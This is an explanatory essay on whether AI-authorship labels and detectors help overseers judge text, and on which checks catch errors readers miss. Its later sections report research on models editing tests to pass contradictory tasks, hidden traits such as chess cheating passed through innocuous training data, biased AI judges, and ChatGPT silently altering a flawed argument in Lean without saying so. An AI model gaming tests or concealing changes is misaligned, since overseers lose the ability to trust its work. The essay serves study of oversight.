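Most readers will never query a watermark detector, so if they learn where a text came from, it will probably be from a label such as "AI-generated". The label improves their judgement only if it helps them tell good texts from bad ones, or true claims from false ones, but it may just make them like the text less.

Researchers often test the effect of AI labels by using false ones. If people rate the same story lower when it is credited to ChatGPT than when it is credited to a person, the writing can't be the reason. Disclosure laws call for true labels, but a comparison that uses only true labels mixes the effect of the label with differences between the texts. Many readers see no label and only suspect that AI wrote the text.

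### Stories credited to people and to ChatGPT

In 2026 Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published an experiment in *Judgment and Decision Making*. As MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes it, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. (The preprint, *Bot or not*, has 1,498 participants in this experiment.) The researchers told half the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

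Participants rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Believing that a person had written a story added another 3%. AI stories that the researchers had passed off as human received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

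The label mattered about half as much as the text did. If the two effects add, true labels would cut the AI stories' lead in quality from 6% to about 3%, and swapped labels would raise it to about 9%. Six stories are too few to show that ChatGPT writes better fiction than people do. The label result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on which stories happened to be good.

In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed who had written each. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, which the preprint describes as no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

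### Swapping the labels

*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from the English translation of a book by Raymond Queneau that retells one dull anecdote about a bus ride in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Then 556 people saw pairs of passages and chose which better matched the named style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw them swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task.

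| Labels | People chose the AI version | AI judges chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

There is no correct answer to how Cockney a passage is, so we can't tell whether the true labels improved people's choices. But swapping the labels shifted people's preferences nearly as far in the opposite direction, toward the AI version, which should not have happened if true labels had made them read more carefully.

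The AI judges reacted to the labels about two and a half times as strongly as people did. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the gap between swapped and true labels was still 25.8 percentage points. Developers often use models to score other models' outputs, and an overseer who does this should first remove any statement of where the outputs came from.

The human label in this experiment carried Queneau's name, so respect for a famous author could explain some of the effect on people. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans mostly avoided that problem in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. All their texts came from ChatGPT, and the label credited either ChatGPT or a person. According to their *Online Appendix*, the person was often just "a participant in a prior study". In two of the experiments with that wording, the AI label clearly lowered ratings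 of creativity, quality and enjoyment. In another, it clearly lowered only enjoyment. The effect evidently doesn't require a famous name, though it doesn't appear on every measure every time.

Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that an AI label lowered ratings of creative writing by an average of 6.2% across 16 experiments. The researchers could not reliably reduce this penalty by describing the AI in more human terms or presenting the text as a collaboration. Their abstract, reprinted by Lewis (2026) in *Selling Advice*, attributes the penalty to readers finding the work less authentic. Stuff's *Your favorite story won’t be written by AI* (2024) describes similar experiments with more than 2,000 people, in which an AI label made stories less appealing and readers more sceptical, regardless of who had written the stories.

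### What people say and what they do

A lower rating doesn't always change what people do. In an experiment reported in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025), participants spent as much time and money on a story labelled as AI-generated as on one credited to a person.

The label also made little difference to how much persuasive messages changed readers' minds. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) used four messages written by GPT-4o, each supporting a different policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. One group saw a label crediting "an expert AI model", another saw a label crediting a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before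 and after reading.

Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. People had noticed the labels, since 94.6% of those with the AI label and 89.3% of those with the human label believed them. But the labels hardly changed the effect of the message:

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to +0.80 |
| AI label against no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to +1.96 |

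The groups also didn't differ significantly in how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. The AI label may still have had a small effect, but it is unlikely to have removed more than about 1.7 points compared with no label, less than a fifth of the persuasion. Among older participants, however, the message was about 3.1 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one. When the researchers excluded everyone who had disbelieved the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance.

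Being persuaded by these messages wasn't necessarily poor judgement. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in them beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label helps people reject false claims. The messages also relied on evidence and concerned policies on which few people had firm views. The label described the writer as an "expert" AI model, which sounds more impressive than the plain "AI-generated" that a website would probably use.

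Other studies disagree about labels and persuasion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes two experiments. In one, people judged arguments credited to AI significantly less persuasive than identical ones credited to people, especially to experts. In the other, disclosing AI authorship hardly mattered when messages matched the reader's personality. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people moved towards an argument's conclusion, which can happen even when they call the argument unpersuasive.

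### Labelled news, true and false

News is a better test of judgement because a headline can be false. Altay and Gilardi (2023) reported that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines are true or a person wrote them. They attributed this to people assuming that AI did the whole job. Distrust of computer-written news predates today's language models. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which readers preferred articles they believed a person had written, although computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility in a blind test.

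Whether general distrust helps depends on how many of the labelled items are false. Suppose people believe 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and a label lowers both figures by 10 points. They now reject more true headlines and accept fewer false ones:

| Share of labelled headlines that are true | Misjudged without the label | Misjudged with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 30% |
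| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 38% | 30% |

In this example, the label makes people more sceptical of all headlines without making them better at telling true from false. That is useful on a site full of fabricated stories and harmful on one where a newspaper uses a model to summarise its own accurate reporting. To improve judgement on both sites, a label would have to lower belief in false headlines more than in true ones, for instance by prompting readers to look things up.

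Labels could also make unlabelled texts seem more trustworthy. If half the posts on a site are AI-written and 60% of those carry a label, then 29% of the unlabelled posts are AI-written. A reader who assumed that unlabelled posts had human authors would be wrong about that 29%, and might also overestimate how accurate those posts are.

It is unclear whether people take a missing label to mean that a person wrote the text. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of people who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. But each participant read only one message, and a missing label might mean much more to people on a site where neighbouring posts have labels.

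### Suspicion without a label

Dibia studied how readers respond when nobody tells them whether AI wrote a book. In early 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, mostly reviews that other customers had voted most helpful. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and flagged 38 reviews (4.4%). The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and under 6% in each of the other seven categories, which ranged from gardening to American history.

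Two of the accusations are certainly wrong because the books were published before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One reviewer suspected that AI had generated most of a 2018 book, and another wrote that a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT. Dibia thinks "AI-generated" is becoming a general complaint about formulaic writing. All six accusations in the computer security category were about guides to professional exams. These guides are formulaic because they follow the published exam objectives.

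On closer reading, two of the 38 reviews made no claim about AI. Of the other 36, seven gave no evidence, eight pointed to the prose style and seven to shallow content. Only seven mainly cited signs of how the book was produced, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist. Dibia gives more weight to suspicion when several reviewers of one book independently point to that kind of evidence. If several reviewers only dislike the same style, their reviews aren't independent evidence of who wrote the book.

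Reviewers who suspected AI also complained much more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critics did. Their suspicion might have soured their view of the book, or a bad book might have made them suspicious, and the reviews don't show which came first. The order may not matter to a buyer. One reviewer of a herb guide wrote that AI had generated it, that the author did not exist and that it had photos of the wrong plants. Anyone can check the photos against a reference book, and if they are wrong, the guide is unsafe to use whether or not AI generated it.

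Dibia found no sign that suspicion hurt a book's sales rank. The suspected books had a median rank of 5.5 in their categories, compared with 7.0 for the others. This is weak evidence about how suspicion affects sales in general, because the sample included only bestsellers. It would have missed any book whose sales fell so far after an accusation that it was no longer on the list.

### The right to know

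Supporters of labels can reply that readers have a right to know who wrote a text, even if knowing doesn't make them better judges of it. Someone who wants to support human writers needs to know which books they wrote. If readers care about authenticity, as experiments by Raj and colleagues suggest, a true label lets them act on that preference. Il Foglio calls the idea that a human author makes a story worth more an "aesthetic prejudice", but readers can prefer human authors without misjudging the prose. Gallegos and colleagues also accept that labels may help people decide what to read, although their results give little reason to expect labels to make a text less persuasive.

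This is a good argument for true labels, but not for labels based on a guess. If a platform labels everything that a detector flags, it will falsely label some human writers' work as AI-generated, and the swapped-label experiments suggest that the label will make that work seem worse to readers.

Voluntary labels have a different problem, because only honest writers incur the penalty. Dibia cites a study of self-published genre fiction in which none of the books with substantial detected AI text disclosed any use of AI. A right to know therefore needs enforcement, and even perfect enforcement would not reduce the work an overseer must do to check the content.

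### Labels that report a check

A label could instead state what someone has checked. On a leaflet about drug doses, it might read: "A pharmacist compared every dose with the national formulary on 4 May. Nobody has checked the storage advice." This gives readers evidence about correctness, and it is equally useful whether a person or a model wrote the leaflet. It also corrects the assumption Altay and Gilardi identified, that an AI label means no person was involved.

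Vaguer label wording probably isn't enough. Raj and colleagues found that mentioning a human collaborator didn't reliably restore readers' enjoyment, although they tested fiction, where there is little to verify. Gallegos and colleagues recommend "cues about the trustworthiness and reliability" of AI content but didn't test any. A direct test would be to give people leaflets with and without wrong doses, vary whether the label states who wrote the leaflet or how it was checked, and count how many wrong doses they accept.

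The test should also include errors in the storage advice. Hosking and colleagues suspected that people's general impression of a text affects how they judge its details, so a pharmacist's name at the top could make the unchecked parts look safer than they are.

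## If readers see no difference, why should origin matter?

A leaflet with the right dose helps patients, and one with the wrong dose harms them, whether a pharmacist or a model wrote it. On this view, if an AI output is as good as a person's, its source is irrelevant, and an overseer who marks it down for being AI-written is ignoring its content.

As with voluntary labels, a penalty for AI origin falls mainly on people who are honest about using a model. Many of those who benefit most from models are writing in a second language. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43–89% more papers once they adopted a model, depending on the archive, compared with 24–46% more for scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. *Large language models reshape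 the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 21 million abstracts, finds that the recent shift in scientific vocabulary is strongest among authors from non-English-speaking settings. Even a perfect detector would therefore harm these authors most if editors used it as a filter.

Such a filter wouldn't remove people's bad work either. The detectors that Huang and colleagues built flagged none of the human proofs that a model judged to be wrong.

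### When the argument holds

The argument is right when the overseer cares only about correctness and already knows whether the output is correct. Once a pharmacist has checked every dose, learning who wrote the leaflet can't change the answer. But overseers often know only that a text seems good. In that case, origin is uninformative only if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{seems good, AI}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{seems good, human})$$

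Readers who see no difference have judged only how the texts seem, so their judgment doesn't show that the texts are equally sound. Suppose reviewers rate 1,000 papers equally highly, and that 400 of the 500 human-written ones are sound, compared with 300 of the 500 AI-written ones. A random paper has a 70% chance of being sound, and learning its origin changes that to 80% if a human wrote it or 60% if an AI did. The actual difference could also go the other way, in which case AI authorship would count in a paper's favour.

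Even in this example, an editor who rejected every AI-written paper would lose 300 sound papers to avoid 200 unsound ones. The difference is a reason to check the AI-written papers more carefully.

### Polish as a sign of effort

Good writing used to take time. If good candidates find that effort easier or more worthwhile than weak ones do, an employer can learn something about a candidate from a well-written cover letter, even without caring about the prose. Economists call this signalling. When a model can write the letter in seconds, weak candidates can send one too.

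*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this change in 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored how closely each cover letter addressed the job, and the site's click records showed how long the applicant spent on it. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250. More tailored letters also reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

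After ChatGPT's release, employers valued tailored cover letters much less, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the job. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing cover letters by simulating the earlier market without them. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case in a model, and nobody has observed these changes in the real market. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also found that cover letters had become less informative, but found no effect on overall matching rates or wages. Both could stay the same even if employers hired different people, although the simulation predicts wages about 5% lower.

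Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar change in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints from three archives and identified likely AI assistance from the words in the abstracts. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough measure of merit. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

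The reversal shows that complex prose means something different in the two groups, so an editor who relies on it needs to know which group a paper belongs to. It doesn't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. Referees could also have caused the reversal by marking papers down for elaborate, AI-sounding prose, in which case complexity would predict rejection even where the science was equally good. The data end in June 2024, so they don't cover the models scientists use now.

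If a detector flags one cover letter or paper, the reader should stop treating its polish as evidence of merit and look for other evidence. The flag doesn't show that the work is poor. If a detector flags a large share of submissions, the editor should stop using polish to sort any of them.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose 100 pharmacists each write a leaflet on the same drug, and each independently has a 1% chance of getting the dose wrong. On average, one leaflet will be wrong, and it will stand out when someone compares it with the others. Now suppose one model writes all 100 leaflets and gives the same dose in each, with a 1% chance that the dose is wrong. The average number of wrong leaflets is still one, but if the dose is wrong, every leaflet is wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

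Real models fall between these extremes. *Artificial Hivemind* gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. It measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

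*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the critique of that work, found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Similar wording can also express different ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that entries to Kaggle programming contests had become more alike in their literal code, but found no evidence that the contestants' approaches had.

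Hashimoto and colleagues built the diversity part of HUSE to measure this kind of narrowing, which does little harm when it only affects metaphors. Shared mistakes are a bigger concern for an overseer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

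Random picking is a weak baseline, because people and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. If the answer key has mistakes, good models will also agree on correct answers that are marked wrong. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline and on which models and questions you include.

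The same caution applies to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some of this correlation is automatic, since even two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

For two models that each judge whether claims are true, the share of false claims that both accept is

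$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%.

Using two models from different companies may not greatly reduce the false claims that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates matter at least as much as the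 difference between them.

Origin matters when an overseer treats several texts as independent evidence. If five websites give the same dose and a detector flags all five as AI-generated, their agreement should count for less. If one site contains an error, the overseer should check the others for the same error. But a flag on a single site is not evidence that the dose it gives is wrong.

### When the text has to come from a person

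The origin of a text can matter even when we know the text is correct. A witness's statement that a car ran a red light is evidence because the witness was there. If a model that has never heard of the accident produces the same sentence, it is worthless as testimony even if it is true. Similarly, a teacher reads a student's essay to find out what the student can do.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) point out in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that how much the same evidence of AI use matters can depend heavily on the setting. Signs that a model drafted most of a text are decisive in a closed-book exam but mean little in a marketing document.

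The ratings that developers use to train models also need to come from people. If paid raters ask a chatbot which answer is better, the reward model will learn the chatbot's preferences, including its mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked an answer correct when both models had made the same mistake.

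Developers who pay for human data may get AI output instead. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* describes a small set of paid human answers to three prompts. The researchers suspected that most were AI-generated and didn't use them as a baseline. A detector can at least screen written answers like these. But a rating is often just a click, with no text to test, so a developer has to control how raters do the work.

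### AI use in peer review

An editor asks for a review to get the judgement of an expert who has read the paper. Pangram Labs estimated that a model had written more than 20% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full. *Sem-Detect* (2026) applied two detectors to reviews of about 600 of the conference's papers:

| Detector | AI-generated | Human, refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens (Pangram Labs) | 24% | 32% | 44% |
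| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true figures. Results from both detectors suggest that more than half of the reviews had some help from AI, but they differ on how often a model wrote the whole review. Reviews written by a model are hard to distinguish from human reviews that a model only polished. Huang and colleagues' original detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of these polished reviews, even at a threshold meant to flag only one unassisted human text in 20,000. A later version with a separate category for polished text classified at most 3% of them as AI-generated.

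*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained a detector on ICLR reviews from 2021 and found that the share of reviews it flagged rose every year from 2022 to 2025. This trend is clearer than the exact share in any year, because a detector can be wrong about some reviews and still show a real rise, as long as its error rates stay about the same from year to year.

Conferences have responded with different rules, which Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia compare. ICLR 2026 required reviewers to declare any use of a language model. NeurIPS 2026 let reviewers use only a conference-approved model, and only on certain papers. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) describes how PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, responded. It had noticed reviews that seemed to be AI-generated but weren't declared as such, and people who declared their use of AI but published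 several reviews very quickly. It now says that people should author all reviews, but wants to avoid a punitive policy.

ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

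This result is only weak evidence that origin is irrelevant. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment measured the effect of announcing a ban, which may be much smaller than the effect of AI on a review. The acceptance decisions could also be similar without being good. The survey does show that the unenforced ban put honest reviewers at a disadvantage, since they went without help that others used.

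A detector can't enforce most of these rules by itself. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give the example of a reviewer who writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English, which most conferences allow. Another reviewer pastes a confidential paper into a public chatbot, then writes the whole review without a model's help. The second reviewer has broken the rules, but a detector is more likely to flag the first. Violations may also be rare, in which case even an accurate detector can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose that a flag should first lead to a request for clarification and should never be enough for a sanction.

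Some reviewers use origin to decide which papers to review. Those who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline papers whose prose seems to be mostly AI-generated, because they have less reason to assume that the claims reflect the authors' own judgement. According to the statement, AI prose is an imperfect sign that this judgement is missing and shouldn't decide whether a journal accepts a paper. One refusal harms an author far less than an accusation of misconduct would, but if most reviewers signed, authors who had used a model only to fix their English might struggle to get a review.

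### Text that trains other models

Some differences between texts have no effect on readers but can change a model trained on them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

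1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

A person reading the numbers would find nothing about cats. The likely explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and that the internal adjustments the student makes to imitate those choices also change what it says about animals. This usually requires both models to come from the same base model. For example, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

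The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains an add-on. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share rose to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on but only 10.3% with a very large one. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also largely disappeared when they removed the model's standing instructions before testing it.

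Later work extends the effect beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests, and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, or to 59.8% when both models used a more restricted form of LoRA. Answers from an untrained teacher produced no improvement.

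They also used lists of numbers to pass on a tendency to cheat at chess. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. But the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which someone collecting text from the web would not have. All the students in these experiments used LoRA, so the results don't show that the effect survives full training.

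Ordinary prose can carry traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had a model with a hidden preference paraphrase texts faithfully and found strong transfer for two of the five traits it tested. It used only one small model, and no person checked that the paraphrases were faithful. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), summaries almost always passed on a preference for whales but never one for giraffes. The paper also presents a method that, in tests on a small Qwen model, found and blocked such transfer without making the student worse at its task.

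For someone choosing training data, the useful facts are which model wrote the data, what instructions or training that model had received, and whether it shares a base with the model to be trained. A detector that only separates AI from human writing provides none of these facts, and it can't be used to determine whether a particular text carries a trait. But a developer can use it to identify batches sold as human-written that need a closer look.

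## Which checks catch errors that readers miss?

An overseer who knows who or what wrote a text still has to check whether it is right. The most dependable methods are running the program, opening the cited source, or having a computer check the proof line by line, because these don't rely on anyone's impression of the text. When none of these is possible, people can judge with help, or a model can judge for them.

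### Hidden tests for code

People test a program by running it on inputs whose correct outputs are known and comparing the results. This assumes that the tests cover what matters, but Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed that tests written in a hurry often don't.

The tests also need to stay hidden from the model. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by breaking the instructions, for instance by editing the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero.

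Code can pass good tests and still be unusable. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source software projects. The code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but when METR's staff reviewed passing code by hand, none of the code they reviewed was ready to merge. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between benchmark scores and usable work has not closed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of model capabilities.

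### Tracing claims to sources

Source tracing can catch unsupported claims in prose that readers miss when they see a link but don't open it. The checker splits the text into single claims, finds the relevant passage in the source cited for each one, and judges whether it supports the claim. A link alone is weak evidence of support. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements in medical answers by GPT-4o with web search. Nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

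The method fails when the source is wrong. If the national formulary has a misprint, a leaflet that copies the misprint will pass. Mathematics has a well-documented case of a faulty source, because researchers recently used a computer to check one of its largest bodies of published work.

### Computer-checked proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A person reading a proof may skim a dull case or trust a famous author, but Lean rejects the proof if any step is missing.

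In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The theorem gives the complete list of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

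The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables or a missing condition, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The project's paper, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), proves the theorem by another route.

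Tracing sources would not have caught this error, because the articles that mathematicians cited for the theorem were real and said what the citations claimed. Expertise was not enough either, since specialists in the subject wrote and used these articles.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0.

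Misstating a claim as something false is harmless, because any attempt to prove it will fail. The dangerous misstatements are true but too weak, because a proof of one will pass the check without revealing the error.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom's final theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups on the list. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked those definitions carefully, and the existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that they are right. But while the proof would have failed if a definition had accidentally left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false, accidentally letting extra groups in would only have made the theorem easier to prove.

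Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume it did.

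A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, as setting x to 0 shows. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof.

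Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that Lean has established the theorem and don't claim that the paper's own argument is wrong, but they say the paper still needs ordinary peer review. They also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate all mathematical prose. That limit doesn't prevent anyone from comparing one paper with its code.

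*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares selected parts of the published papers with the Lean code of Anthropic's proof. One AI agent made the comparison, and a second challenged its report. The final theorem matches Fermat's claim about positive integers. Many intermediate results differ from the papers, usually by covering a narrower case, but none of the differences established an error.

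Someone also has to run the check. Xena's first attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof ran out of memory, and compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has had a bug in the part that guarantees its results, so a successful run is not absolute proof, but it is far stronger evidence than a careful reading.

### More time, expertise and discussion

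Most texts can't be written in Lean or run as a program, so people have to judge them. Extra time helps when raters couldn't otherwise read the material, as with the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' study. It is less clear how much it helps when there is no agreed answer.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals for new research from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair, grouped by the first researcher's confidence.

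| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Nearly all of that increase depends on the filter, because agreement across all judgements was slightly lower after discussion. Among the confident judgements, the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance, because it is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

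The filter is still useful because it shows an overseer which verdicts to take seriously. But it discards more than four-fifths of the comparisons, and the overseer must decide those some other way or admit that they are undecided.

The researchers in *TASTE* spent about six minutes alone on each proposal and four minutes discussing it. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection seems fair, since some of the disagreements arose only because one person misread a proposal.

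### Critiques written by models

A critique points out a possible error, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it and only has to decide whether the objection holds. This helps when confirming an error is easier than finding it, which is often true of code.

McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted bugs into some of the code and described them, so the researchers knew which bugs a critique should find. The trained critic caught more bugs than people paid to review code. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

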